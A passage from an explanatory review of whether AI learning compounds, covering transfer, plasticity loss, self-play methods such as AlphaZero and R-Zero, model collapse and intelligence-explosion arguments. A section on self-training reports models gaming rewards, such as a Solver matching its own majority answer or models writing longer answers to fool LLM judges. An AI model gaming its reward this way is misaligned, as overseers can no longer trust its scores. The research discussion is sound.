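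That evidence is indirect, because methods also spread through publications and researchers who change jobs. Patel's view does fit the learning curves, though. If progress slows because useful examples are rare, collecting or producing more of them should speed it up. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues cite earlier work in which careful selection of training data improved performance faster than the power law predicts, in theory and in practice. But nobody has measured how much of the recent gain comes from better data. Epoch AI's method can't separate the effects of better data and better algorithms, since both raise a model's score for the same computation. A direct test would train models using 2024 methods on 2026 data, and using 2026 methods on 2024 data.

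## Whether earlier learning makes the next task cheaper

Scaling laws for language models describe how error changes on one large task, predicting text. A more direct test of compounding is whether a network that has learned one task needs fewer examples to learn another, and whether that reduction keeps growing as the network learns more.

### Thrun's question

The computer scientist Sebastian Thrun posed this question in 1996 in *Is Learning The n-th Thing Any Easier Than Learning The First?* His learners had to tell a shoe from a pair of sunglasses after seeing one picture of each. Some of them also received 100 pictures of each of five other objects, including a hat and a hammer. These extra pictures could show how any object's appearance changes with angle, size and lighting. One method trained a network on pairs of them to judge whether both showed the same object. The network could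 then compare a new picture with its one picture of the shoe.

Methods that ignored the other objects were right about 60% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Most methods that used the other objects scored about 75%. With 20 training examples, an ordinary network scored 88.4% and the best method with transfer scored 90.8%, a much smaller gap. Earlier learning therefore helped most when examples were scarce. But Thrun tested only one new task after five others, so the results can't show whether a sixtieth object would be easier to learn than a sixth.

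### What related tasks can share

*Learning Model Bias*, which Jonathan Baxter wrote in the mid-1990s and posted online in 2019, explains why the saving should level off. Suppose n tasks share a representation, such as the lower layers of a network, and each task also has a small output part of its own. If a learner studies all the tasks together, the number of examples it needs of each is at most about

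a + b/n

Here a is the number of examples needed to learn the part specific to each task, and b is the number needed to learn the representation the tasks share. The tasks split b equally. If a = 100 and b = 900, one task needs 1,000 examples, ten tasks need 190 each, and a hundred need 109 each. The number per task never falls below 100, however many tasks there are.

*A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Bias Learning* (2019) points out that an upper bound like this doesn't prove that learning tasks together is more efficient. The paper instead calculates how much information each task requires. It finds that a learner gains nothing from learning tasks together once it knows the true prior, meaning how likely each possible task is in its environment.

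Baxter also trained networks on functions of ten bits whose value depends only on how many of the bits are ones. A network trained on 131 examples of one such function learned it perfectly, but its features did not distinguish two ones from three or four, because the function gave the same answer for all of them. A network trained on 31 examples of each of 13 such functions learned features that distinguished every count. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, prove more generally that a new task needs only enough examples to learn the part specific to it, provided the earlier tasks were diverse enough to reveal all the features it needs.

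Tasks usually arrive one at a time. In *Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure*, Wang, Zhang and Vinayak (2025) analyse a learner that first tests its current representation on a few examples of each new task. It moves on if the result is good enough; otherwise, it collects more examples and relearns the representation from this task and the earlier ones where the representation failed the test. They prove that the number of these updates has a limit that doesn't depend on how many tasks arrive.

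In a test with 50 artificial tasks, the learner built or updated its representation three times when the tasks shared three features, and about five times when they shared five. With three shared features, the settings imply that a task needs about 3,600 examples if the current representation fits it, and about 68,000 more if it triggers an update. After the last update, every task needs about 3,600 examples.

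Earlier learning transfers to later tasks here, but it doesn't compound. The floor follows from the assumption that one fixed representation is enough for every task, whereas in the toy grammar each level of features made the next one learnable.

### What English is worth to a model learning Python

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, were the first to measure transfer in language models in units of data. They trained some models on Python code from scratch. They pretrained others on English text and then fine-tuned them, meaning that they continued the training on a smaller set of Python code. The *effective data transferred*, D_T, is the extra Python that a model of the same size would have needed, starting from scratch, to do as well as the fine-tuned one. When Python was scarce, the results fitted

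D_T = 19,000 × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38

where D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning and N is the number of parameters.

For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives a D_T of about 142 million characters, so pretraining on English was equivalent to nearly 500 times the Python the model saw. Hernandez and colleagues estimated about 1,000 times from the measured curves, so the formula is only a rough guide. With ten times as much Python, D_T rises to 215 million characters, only 72 times what the model saw. Making the model ten times larger multiplies D_T by 2.4, about as much as a hundredfold increase in Python would.

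Pretraining transferred better when its data was closer to the new task. For the same 40-million-parameter model, the fitted formula gives about 546 million characters when half the pretraining data is code in other programming languages, nearly four times the figure for pretraining on English alone.

Pretraining on text could hurt performance when Python data was plentiful. With more than 100 million characters of Python, models with a million parameters did better when trained from scratch. Some small pretrained models never caught up, even with 10 or 100 times the data that a model trained from scratch needed to get within about 1% of its best performance. Hernandez and colleagues called this *ossification*, because the weights seemed to have hardened into a form that no longer adapted well. They had not tuned the training settings for fine-tuning, so a better procedure might have helped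 these models. They also acknowledged that large models might behave differently.

Pretraining also can't replace all the examples of a task. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses the term *transfer gap* for the limit on fine-tuning that remains even with unlimited pretraining data. The gap plays the same role as Baxter's a, and when it is wide, it is worth spending money to collect examples of the task itself.

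### Pretraining on heartbeats and particles

More recently, Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026) looked for transfer outside language. In *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, they pretrained more than 120 networks on up to 2.3 million recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They then tested them on 11 other datasets, with tasks ranging from reading adults' recordings to detecting structural heart disease.

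The kind of pretraining mattered a great deal. Some networks learned to predict six diagnoses that experts had labelled. Others learned without labels, either by filling in missing heartbeats or by recognising which segments came from the same recording. Li and colleagues then froze each network and trained a single layer on top of it for each new task, much as in Baxter's theory. They related the reducible loss on the new task to the reducible loss in pretraining by a power law with exponent κ. If κ is 1, halving the reducible loss in pretraining halves it on the new task, but if κ is 0.25, the reducible loss on the new task falls by only 16%.

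On kinds of clinical task absent from pretraining, networks pretrained without labels transferred up to 7.6 times as efficiently by this measure as those pretrained with labels. The comparison is loose because the two kinds of network minimise different losses in pretraining, but the networks pretrained without labels also generally had lower losses on those tasks. This fits the theory's condition about diversity, since a network can learn to predict six diagnoses without learning much else about a heartbeat. Size was a less reliable advantage. Li and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which a network with 3.8 million parameters matched or beat pretrained networks more than 20 times larger.

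Results for larger networks are more favourable in particle physics. *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) reports 300 fine-tuning runs across 12 network sizes. Pretraining on data that included hypothetical physics beyond the Standard Model lowered the loss at every size, and by more for larger networks.

Pretraining might even change the exponent of the learning curve on the next task. *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, error on a new task falls at a faster rate with the number of examples if the model was pretrained on more data. This would help more than reducing the number of examples needed by a fixed factor. If pretraining raised the exponent from 0.25 to 0.5, halving the reducible error would take 4 times as many examples instead of 16 times as many.

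These experiments are good evidence of transfer, but each network had at most one large round of earlier training, so they don't show what happens as a learner goes from its second task to its hundredth.

### Examples in the prompt

A language model can also learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. This ability, called in-context learning, comes from earlier learning, since small models trained on about as many words as a child encounters can't do it reliably.

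Hernandez and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much training data such examples can replace. For a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model from 2020, pretraining on text alone would be equivalent to training on about 370 million characters of Python. Adding 300 characters of examples, a few lines of code, would multiply that by 2.8. Those few lines would therefore replace more than 600 million characters of training data for a model that starts from scratch. The estimate is speculative, because it extends the formula to models a hundred times larger and amounts of data 100,000 times smaller than those measured. It also assumes that an example in the prompt helps as much as one used for fine-tuning.

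In-context learning can make new tasks very easy to learn, but, as with the pretrained networks for tables, the weights stay fixed and nothing carries over to the next task. Learning will keep getting easier only if the system retains something from each task, in its weights or in a separate store.

### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) showed in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that continuing to train a network, the obvious way to retain what it learns, can eventually make new tasks harder to learn under standard methods. They trained a network on a long series of tasks, each of which was to distinguish two kinds of picture, such as cats and houses. An earlier version, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), describes the design in detail. Each task had 1,200 training pictures and 200 test pictures,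 and the network went through the training pictures 250 times before moving on. The pairs came in random order, so later tasks were no harder on average than earlier ones.

Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a simple linear classifier. With some training settings, accuracy rose at first, as one would expect from transfer, and then declined. The data had only 1,000 classes, so each appeared in about four of the 2,000 tasks. The network did worse on later tasks even though it had already seen many of the pictures.

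In a second test, a larger network learned to recognise five classes, then ten, and so on up to 100. Dohare and colleagues compared it at each stage with a network trained from scratch on the same classes. The experienced network was better at first but fell behind after 40 classes, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. A third test used a simulated four-legged robot that learned to walk by trial and error. Even when its surroundings never changed, the robot's performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed.

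Inside these networks, many units stopped responding to almost any input, others became redundant, and the weights often kept growing. Several remedies worked. With a penalty on large weights, the picture network kept improving for at least 5,000 tasks. *Continual backpropagation*, devised by Dohare and colleagues, works even better. At each step it resets a tiny fraction of the least-used units to random values, so the network always has some fresh units to learn with. Loss of plasticity is therefore a fault of standard training methods, not an unavoidable result of learning many tasks. The improvement over 5,000 tasks is some of the best evidence that earlier learning can keep helping later learning, although each class had appeared about ten times by then, so part of the gain may come from familiar pictures.

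In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) looked for the same problem in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, measured how quickly its error fell, and discarded the copy.

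For the larger models, Vietnamese became slightly easier to learn at first and then harder. The 314-million-parameter model's average error during this training fell by a little over 1.5% compared with its result after the first cycle. The two smallest models got worse from the second cycle onwards. The first cycle may have helped a great deal, but the test can't measure that because it uses the result after that cycle as the baseline. Dozens of further cycles added very little. Vietnamese is a severe test of transfer, since the researchers chose it for its distance from the other eight languages.

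The decline began after about

0.000013 × P^0.83

language blocks of 5 billion tokens, where P is the number of parameters outside the model's vocabulary table. Doubling the size of the model therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. Abrupt switches between languages were not the whole cause, because three small models that trained on all eight languages mixed together also declined eventually. Nor did any single internal symptom explain it. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in one layer went almost silent, but the 12-million-parameter model declined more without a similar rise in silent units. The researchers suggest stronger limits on the weights and resetting idle units, but they did not test these remedies on their language models.

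### Longer pretraining, harder fine-tuning

More pretraining can make a language model better at predicting text but a worse starting point for fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, saved at different points in pretraining, and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better before fine-tuning than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following test and about 2% lower on a reasoning benchmark, which put it level with a version that had half as much pretraining.

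Springer and colleagues traced the problem to models becoming more sensitive to changes in their weights. They pretrained small models for different lengths of time and added the same amount of random noise to their weights. The longer a model had been pretrained, the more the noise damaged its predictions. The same noise can damage more in a model that has learned more features. Fine-tuning also disturbs the weights, and past a certain point the extra damage outweighs the benefit of extra pretraining.

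Taking smaller steps during fine-tuning, or penalizing large changes to the original weights, can delay the problem, but either can also keep the model from learning the new task well. This conflict does not arise if the best step size shrinks quickly enough as pretraining goes on, so longer pretraining does not always do harm.

Models with 7 billion parameters showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens. This is consistent with the formula that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted, although the two studies measured different things. The formula puts the onset of the problem at about 1.8 trillion tokens for 1 billion parameters, 9 trillion for 7 billion, and 10 trillion for 8 billion. Meta trained Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion tokens, so the problem could affect models that people use. But that calculation extends the formula to a model 25 times larger than any the researchers trained.

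### Forgetting

Learning a new task may also make a network worse at old ones, which is called *catastrophic forgetting*. Unlike a network that has lost plasticity, the network can still learn, but it does not keep what it knew. It uses the same weights for many tasks, so a change that reduces the error on one may increase it on another. The remedies that Springer and colleagues list include mixing in examples of earlier tasks and penalising large changes to the weights.

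In 2024, Dohare and colleagues reported that the usual way to add a large amount of new data was to discard the old network and train another from scratch on the old and new data together. This avoids both problems, but nothing the old network learned carries over to the new one. If data arrives in ten equal batches, training on each batch once takes ten units of work, while retraining from scratch each time takes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 units. Each new batch therefore takes more work to add than the last, whereas it would take less if learning compounded.

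### Agents that keep notes

A system can store what it learns as text or code instead of changing its weights. An AI agent, a program in which a language model carries out tasks with tools, might save a working script or a summary of a long search and look it up when it gets a similar task. The stored material doesn't interfere with the model's other abilities, and a later model can read it too.

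In *Knowledge Compounding*, Wen and Ku (2026) tested whether earlier learning lowers the cost of later questions, using an agent that maintains its own wiki. After answering a question, the agent writes the answer and any new facts into linked pages for later use. They compared the agent's total cost for four questions with that of two systems that keep nothing.

| System | Tokens for four questions |
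|---|---|
| Retrieves short passages from the original documents | 13,600 |
| Writes and consults a wiki | 47,000 |
| Puts the full documents in every prompt | 305,000 |

The wiki cost much less than rereading everything, but it cost more than three times as much as simple retrieval and took about 24 times as long (81 seconds against 3.4). Wen and Ku argue that part of this cost is an investment, because the agent produced one page of synthesis and five new facts that it could use again. Whether the investment is worthwhile depends on how often later questions need that material, and four questions are far too few to tell.

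Their claim that costs fall over time comes from a model, not from measurements. In the model, the share of the needed information that the wiki holds rises quickly at first and then more slowly. If each question fills in a fifth of what is missing, the wiki covers 67% after five questions, 89% after ten and 99% after twenty. Costs then level off at what it takes to look things up and keep the wiki current, which Wen and Ku expect to remain above the cost of simple retrieval. Even if the model is right, costs stop falling once the wiki covers a subject, and they rise again when the agent moves on to a new one.

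Other memory systems have clearer savings. Wen and Ku cite one called Memori, which used about 1,294 tokens per question, roughly 5% of what including the whole history would take. But they note that such studies compare token use at one moment and don't track it from task to task. Stored answers mainly save an agent from repeating work. To reduce the work needed for unfamiliar tasks, the store would have to contain methods or general rules that apply beyond the cases they came from.

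Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues (2018) point out in *Forgetting and consolidation for incremental and cumulative knowledge acquisition systems* that finding the right piece of knowledge gets less efficient as a collection grows. Their system rates each rule by how much it shortens the description of the evidence, deletes some of the worst, and promotes the best to a permanent collection. Only promoted rules can help with new problems, which keeps the system from building on guesses. It can later demote a rule that proves less useful. An agent that keeps every note also risks building on errors. Wen and Ku cite a 2025 study which found that agents tend to repeat the output stored with a similar earlier task, so a mistake in one note can pass into the next.

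## Experiments in which models learn from their own output

A learner that runs short of outside data can try to make its own by inventing problems, attempting them, and training on the attempts that seem to have worked. Board-game programs have gone from random moves to superhuman play this way, while language models have usually improved for a few rounds and then got worse.

### How AlphaZero learned from its own games

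DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go, and its successor AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced the method in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The seed is the rules of the game, a search procedure and a deep network with random weights. For any position, the network gives each move a probability and estimates who will win.

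Before each move, the program looks ahead by running many simulations (1,600 in AlphaGo Zero). Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly picks the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average evaluation of the positions the move has led to so far. U is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The search therefore begins with moves the network favours, but shifts to others if those moves lead to poor evaluations. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the program updates Q for every move along the way.

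Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 60% and another 10%, but the search finds that the first keeps leading to poor positions. The search might end with 300 visits to the first move and 1,200 to the second, or 19% and 75% of the total. The program chooses its move according to these shares. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. Training then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities are closer to the search's shares and its estimate of who will win is closer to the actual result. The improved network guides the next search.

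AlphaGo Zero's network is trained to imitate the moves its search finds, which are better than those it would choose without searching. After 40 days of training, the network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played the move it rated highest, and 5,185 when it searched first. Even without search, it was nearly as strong as the 2015 version of AlphaGo (3,144), which had learned from human games, used search and beaten the European champion.

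Exact rules let the program correct its own errors. If the network overrated a losing plan, the program lost games with it, and training on those results lowered the estimate. NELL had no such check on its beliefs. The opponent also improved at the same rate as the learner, because it was the same program, so the games stayed even. The result of an even game carries one bit of information, but if one side wins 99% of the time, the result carries only 0.08 bits on average. A beginner who played only against a champion would therefore learn very little from losing.

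AlphaGo Zero replaced its best network only when a new one beat it in at least 55% of games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) explain in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that AlphaZero dropped this test and always used its latest network for self-play.

### Where AlphaZero's progress slowed

In its first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games over three days. After three hours it was capturing stones greedily, like a human beginner, and after 19 hours it was using basic ideas about influence and territory. After 36 hours it overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0. A network of the same design that learned from human games was stronger at first, but the self-taught program overtook it within a day.

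Silver and colleagues then trained a network with twice as many blocks of layers for 40 days, on 29 million games. It finished 1,446 rating points above AlphaGo Lee. The two runs don't form a single curve because the networks differed, but progress clearly slowed after the first few days.

In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading program, after 300,000 of its 700,000 training steps. The fully trained version won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. That score of 64% is a lead of about 100 rating points, so the remaining 400,000 steps brought only a modest further gain. Part of the lead may also have come from the longer thinking time in the match, since AlphaZero benefited more than Stockfish from extra time. But the rating scale understates progress in chess because strong players draw so often. If perfect play leads to a draw, as experts believe, there is also a limit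 to how far ahead any program can get.

AlphaZero shows that bootstrapping can produce very strong game players without human examples, though AlphaZero needed a great deal of computation. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the self-play games and only 64 to train the networks. It also trained a separate network for each game, so nothing AlphaZero learned from chess made shogi easier to learn.

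### A questioner and a solver

Most questions put to a language model have no rules that determine the right answer. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to build a similar cycle without such rules. They made two copies of a model: a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. Each round has three stages.

1. The Solver answers each of the Challenger's questions ten times. If p is the share of attempts that give the most common answer, the Challenger gets a reward of 1 − 2|p − ½|, less a penalty for writing similar questions in the same batch. Five matching answers out of ten earn 1, eight earn 0.4 and ten earn nothing.
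2. The Challenger writes 8,000 questions. The program keeps those on which between three and seven of the Solver's ten answers agree, and treats the most common answer as correct.
3. The Solver trains to give that answer.

The majority vote does the job that search does in AlphaZero, but less reliably. If half the attempts are right and the mistakes are scattered, the vote is usually right. If three attempts are right and four share the same mistake, the Solver learns the mistake. The Challenger's reward has a related weakness, because the Solver's answers may disagree when a question is badly worded as well as when it is hard.

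The following averages over seven mathematics benchmarks show how the models changed.

| Model size (parameters) | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

All three models ended well above where they began, but nearly all the improvement came in the first round. The largest model improved for longest. As its questions got harder, its labels became less accurate. Huang and colleagues estimate that 79% of the labels were right in the first round and 63% in the third, using GPT-4o's answers as the standard.

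Self-training can also prepare a model to learn more from human examples, though too much of it can undo most of the benefit. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 49.0 after training on human-labelled problems alone, 51.3 when two rounds of R-Zero came first, and 49.6 when three rounds did. An 8-billion-parameter model still benefited from three rounds, scoring 56.8 compared with 53.2 without any.

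### When a round adds nothing new

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, propose a way to detect when a model has little left to learn from its own output. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's questions and answers. They then measure how well it predicts the next round's text. The *learnable information gain* of round t is

C_t = L(D_t) − L(D_(t−1))

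where D_t is the data from round t and L is the average surprise per token for the small model trained on D_(t−1). A positive value means that the new text is harder to predict than the old. If the small model fits the old data exactly, C_t equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the rounds (the extra cost of describing the new data with the old frequencies) plus the change in entropy.

For example, suppose 80% of the questions in one round are about algebra and 20% about geometry, and the next round is evenly divided. If surprise is calculated only from the old topic frequencies, it averages 0.72 bits for the old questions and 1.32 for the new ones, so the gain is 0.60 bits. But if an evenly divided round comes first and the next is 75% algebra, every question in both rounds has a surprise of one bit. The gain is then zero even though the questions have changed, because the loss of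 variety cancels out the divergence. The measure tracks novelty, which a learner needs but which isn't enough for it to improve. It also ignores whether the answers are right, so random nonsense would score highly.

Wang and colleagues ran R-Zero for 15 rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base, the same 4-billion-parameter model that Huang and colleagues used. The gain reached zero in round 3, and accuracy peaked in round 4. They then compared versions of the model by having each attempt 500 new problems eight times.

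| Round | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once in eight attempts | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 3 | 42.3% | 74.6% | 2.74 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

The paper dates the decline from round 9, but accuracy was already nearly five points below its peak in round 8. By the end, the model found about half as many different solutions and failed on many problems it could once solve.

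Six self-training methods, including R-Zero, all improved, plateaued and then declined. For each method, the gain fell below a tenth of its first-round value between one and four rounds before accuracy peaked. That alone is weak evidence for the measure, because any quantity that fell quickly at the start would have given the same early warning. A better test was to stop training once the gain had stayed below that threshold for two rounds. This raised average accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%, within one percentage point of the result from choosing the best round in hindsight.

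### Larger models and true answers

Larger models seem to keep improving for longer. In *Tool-R0*, Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained models to use software tools, such as a flight-booking service. One copy of a model invented requests and another carried them out. The smaller models typically peaked around the third of five rounds, while a model with 3 billion parameters was still improving at the end.

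The larger model also improved more slowly. After three rounds, a model with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 24.9% to 47.8%, while the 3-billion-parameter model rose from 44.0% to 48.5%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did slightly better than copies of it trained on thousands of examples from existing collections, the best of which scored 46.1%. Five rounds are too few to tell whether the larger model had avoided the plateau or just hadn't reached it yet. The designers also specified the subject areas and how many tools each request should involve, so the system didn't have to find a varied set of tasks by itself.

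*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) measured what a model loses by checking its own work. It used puzzles about people who either always tell the truth or always lie. For instance, A says that B is a liar, and B says that both of them tell the truth. B can't be truthful, because then A would be truthful too, and A says that B is a liar. So B is the liar and A tells the truth. Each extra person doubles the number of possible combinations of liars and truth-tellers, from four with two people to 256 with eight.

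In one experiment, a model wrote several solutions to each puzzle, judged each solution repeatedly, and was then trained to prefer those it had judged correct to those it had judged wrong. One round of training raised accuracy from 31.0% to 40.7% for a 4-billion-parameter model, but only from 7.8% to 8.4% for a 1-billion-parameter model. The training puzzles involved two or three people, and the test puzzles involved up to eight.

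| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | All puzzles | Puzzles with 6–8 people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 10.3% |
| One self-checked round | 40.7% | 17.5% |
| Three self-checked rounds | 44.1% | 19.7% |
| One round checked against true answers | 46.6% | 21.4% |
| One self-checked round, then one with true answers | 53.2% | 30.2% |

Successive self-checked rounds added 9.7, 2.6 and 0.8 percentage points, even with the best setting for each round. After the first round, a single round with true answers added 12.5 points. The model could still learn a great deal from these puzzles, but its own judgements no longer gave it the information it needed. The gap almost disappeared when a 12-billion-parameter model criticised and revised its solutions over several turns, reaching 52.8%, compared with 53.6% for training with true answers.

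### Why the gains stop

One explanation is that self-training works only while a model is better at checking answers than at producing them. Suppose it answers correctly with probability p, and accepts a share a of its right answers and b of its wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose a model answers 30% of puzzles correctly, and checking accepts 80% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Then 63% of the accepted answers are correct. If checking accepted correct and wrong answers at the same rate, the share would stay at 30%. For a weak model that answers 7.8% correctly, with checking that accepts 55% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, the share would rise only to 8.5%. These rates are hypothetical, but they show how a small model could gain almost nothing from a method that works well for a larger one. Qi and colleagues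 suggest that a model needs to start at about 30% on these puzzles, though they tested too few sizes to establish a threshold.

Training on accepted answers also uses up this advantage, because it removes the mistakes that the model can recognise and leaves those that it can't, so b rises towards a. The large gain from true answers after self-checking fits this account. But poor labels can't fully explain R-Zero's decline. When Huang and colleagues checked the labels again with Google's Gemini, they found that the smallest model began to worsen when 71% of its labels were still right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was improving when only 49% were.

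Loss of diversity may explain some of the rest. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that R-Zero's questions looked varied but increasingly required the same reasoning. For example, a puzzle about chickens and rabbits can be solved the same way as one about cars and wheels. R-Zero doesn't detect this because it compares only the wording of questions. It also compares them only within one batch, so the Challenger can return to questions from earlier rounds. Li and colleagues had another model translate each question into a short program, and penalised the Challenger for questions whose programs resembled earlier ones. They also mixed old questions into each round's training.

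With these changes, the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving for five rounds and reached 52.6 on the mathematics benchmarks, compared with R-Zero's peak of 49.1. Reducing repetition prolonged the gains, which is good evidence that repetition was part of the problem. But R-Diverse also eventually declined when Wang and colleagues ran it and five other methods for 15 rounds.

Models may also learn to earn the reward without getting better at the task, as one of Eurisko's heuristics did. This is a particular danger when another language model judges the answers. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested nine such judges on 150 pairs of answers in which length, formatting or tone could mislead them. The judges' average accuracy ranged from 36% to 54% without a list of criteria and from 64% to 84% with one, where guessing would score 50%. A model trained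 on the weaker judges' verdicts could easily learn to write longer answers instead of better ones.

R-Zero rewards the Solver for matching the majority of its own answers, without a separate judge. The Solver can earn that reward by giving the same answer every time, whether or not it is right. Gaming the reward and losing diversity are largely the same process here, and both make mistakes harder to detect by voting. Current experiments don't show how much each contributes.

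### Model collapse and the value of the original data

Training a model on its own output can harm it even when the training doesn't try to maximise a reward. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that generative models deteriorate when each generation trains only on the previous generation's output, an effect they called *model collapse*. Rare cases disappear first, and the output eventually loses most of its variety.

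A simple case shows how the errors build up. Suppose a learner estimates people's average height from 100 measurements with a standard deviation of 10 cm. Its typical error is 1 cm. It then generates 100 artificial heights around its estimate with the same standard deviation, discards the real ones and estimates the average again. Each generation adds an independent error of 1 cm. The variances of independent errors add, so after 100 generations the typical error is about √100 × 1 cm = 10 cm.

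Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that the harm comes from discarding the earlier data. Suppose the learner keeps all its data, real and artificial. In generation k, the new heights make up only 1/k of the collection, so their error moves the average only 1/k as far. The total squared error is then

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The typical error therefore stays below 1.3 cm, however many generations follow.

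Keeping the original data prevents collapse in this example, but the error never falls below the learner's initial 1 cm, because the artificial heights contain no new information about real people. To improve its estimate, the learner needs new measurements or some way to reject artificial heights that are wrong. R-Diverse's replay of old questions has the same limitation, because those questions and their labels also came from the models.

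### Exact checks and outside information

Running code can partly make up for the limits of a language model's own judgement. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a model sets itself coding tasks and learns to solve them, with no outside examples of such tasks. Running the code shows whether an answer is right, so the labels don't get worse as the tasks get harder.

Exact checking has not been enough to keep such a system improving. Absolute Zero was another of the six methods that rose and then declined in the 15-round runs. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, it raised the 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics average to 46.4, while R-Zero raised it to 49.9. That comparison isn't a clean test of exact checking, since Absolute Zero practised on code and R-Zero on mathematics. A checker can only determine whether an answer is right, and the system still has to find tasks worth learning from.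 Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that Absolute Zero tended to propose trivial tasks, such as a function that returns its input unchanged.

None of these language-model experiments used a proof checker. A checker would remove false proofs from the training data, but the system would still have to choose which theorems to attempt. This choice is much easier in chess, because every game starts from the same position and a stronger opponent automatically creates harder problems.

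Liu and colleagues argue that a self-training system must also bring in outside information, because the model's questions, answers and judgements all come from the same weights. The knowledge in those weights is finite, though rearranging it can make more of it learnable, an effect their use of epiplexity is meant to capture. They also recommend giving the model more parameters or more time to reason as its data become richer, which is consistent with larger models improving for longer.

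Outside documents have helped, though the evidence that they sustain improvement is weak. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains a model to use a search engine to answer questions written by another copy of itself. The model matched or exceeded strong systems that had learned from prepared questions and answers, but Liu and colleagues report that its performance, too, peaked early and then declined.

A few outside examples can widen the range of questions a model writes. Yu and colleagues had several models write 1,000 questions each and estimated how many distinct kinds each set contained. Without examples, the two most varied sets contained about 11 and 12 kinds. A set prompted with examples from a collection of 175 existing instructions contained 29, more than the 20 in the collection itself. The researchers measured only variety, not whether the extra questions helped a model learn.

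Wang and colleagues tested the effect on learning directly by continuing to train a 4-billion-parameter model on outside problems once their measure indicated that it had little left to learn from its own output. The problems were new to the model and resembled those it had got wrong. Its average mathematics score rose further, from 53.6 to 55.7. Choosing problems this way worked better than picking the same number at random or picking the hardest ones, so a record of a model's failures can help in choosing outside data to train it on.

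## Using knowledge to improve the learner itself

A model that trains on its own answers can add to what it knows, but its learning method stays as its designers left it. In the most ambitious version of compounding, a system also uses its knowledge to improve that method, for example by designing better networks or training procedures. It would then learn faster, and could use what it learned to improve the method again.

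### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. It could build a still better one, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks how much more capable a system becomes when it uses its abilities to improve itself, which he calls the return on *cognitive reinvestment*. A machine might be able to design a better successor but gain so little each time that the improvements soon die away.

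Like Turing, Yudkowsky uses the example of an atomic pile. He defines k as the average number of further neutrons that each neutron leads to. In the first self-sustaining pile, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes. k exceeded 1 only because of a small share of neutrons that arrive late. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth depends on how long each round takes as well as on the return. An AI that improves by rewriting its software could go through each round much faster than one that needs new chip factories before it can improve.

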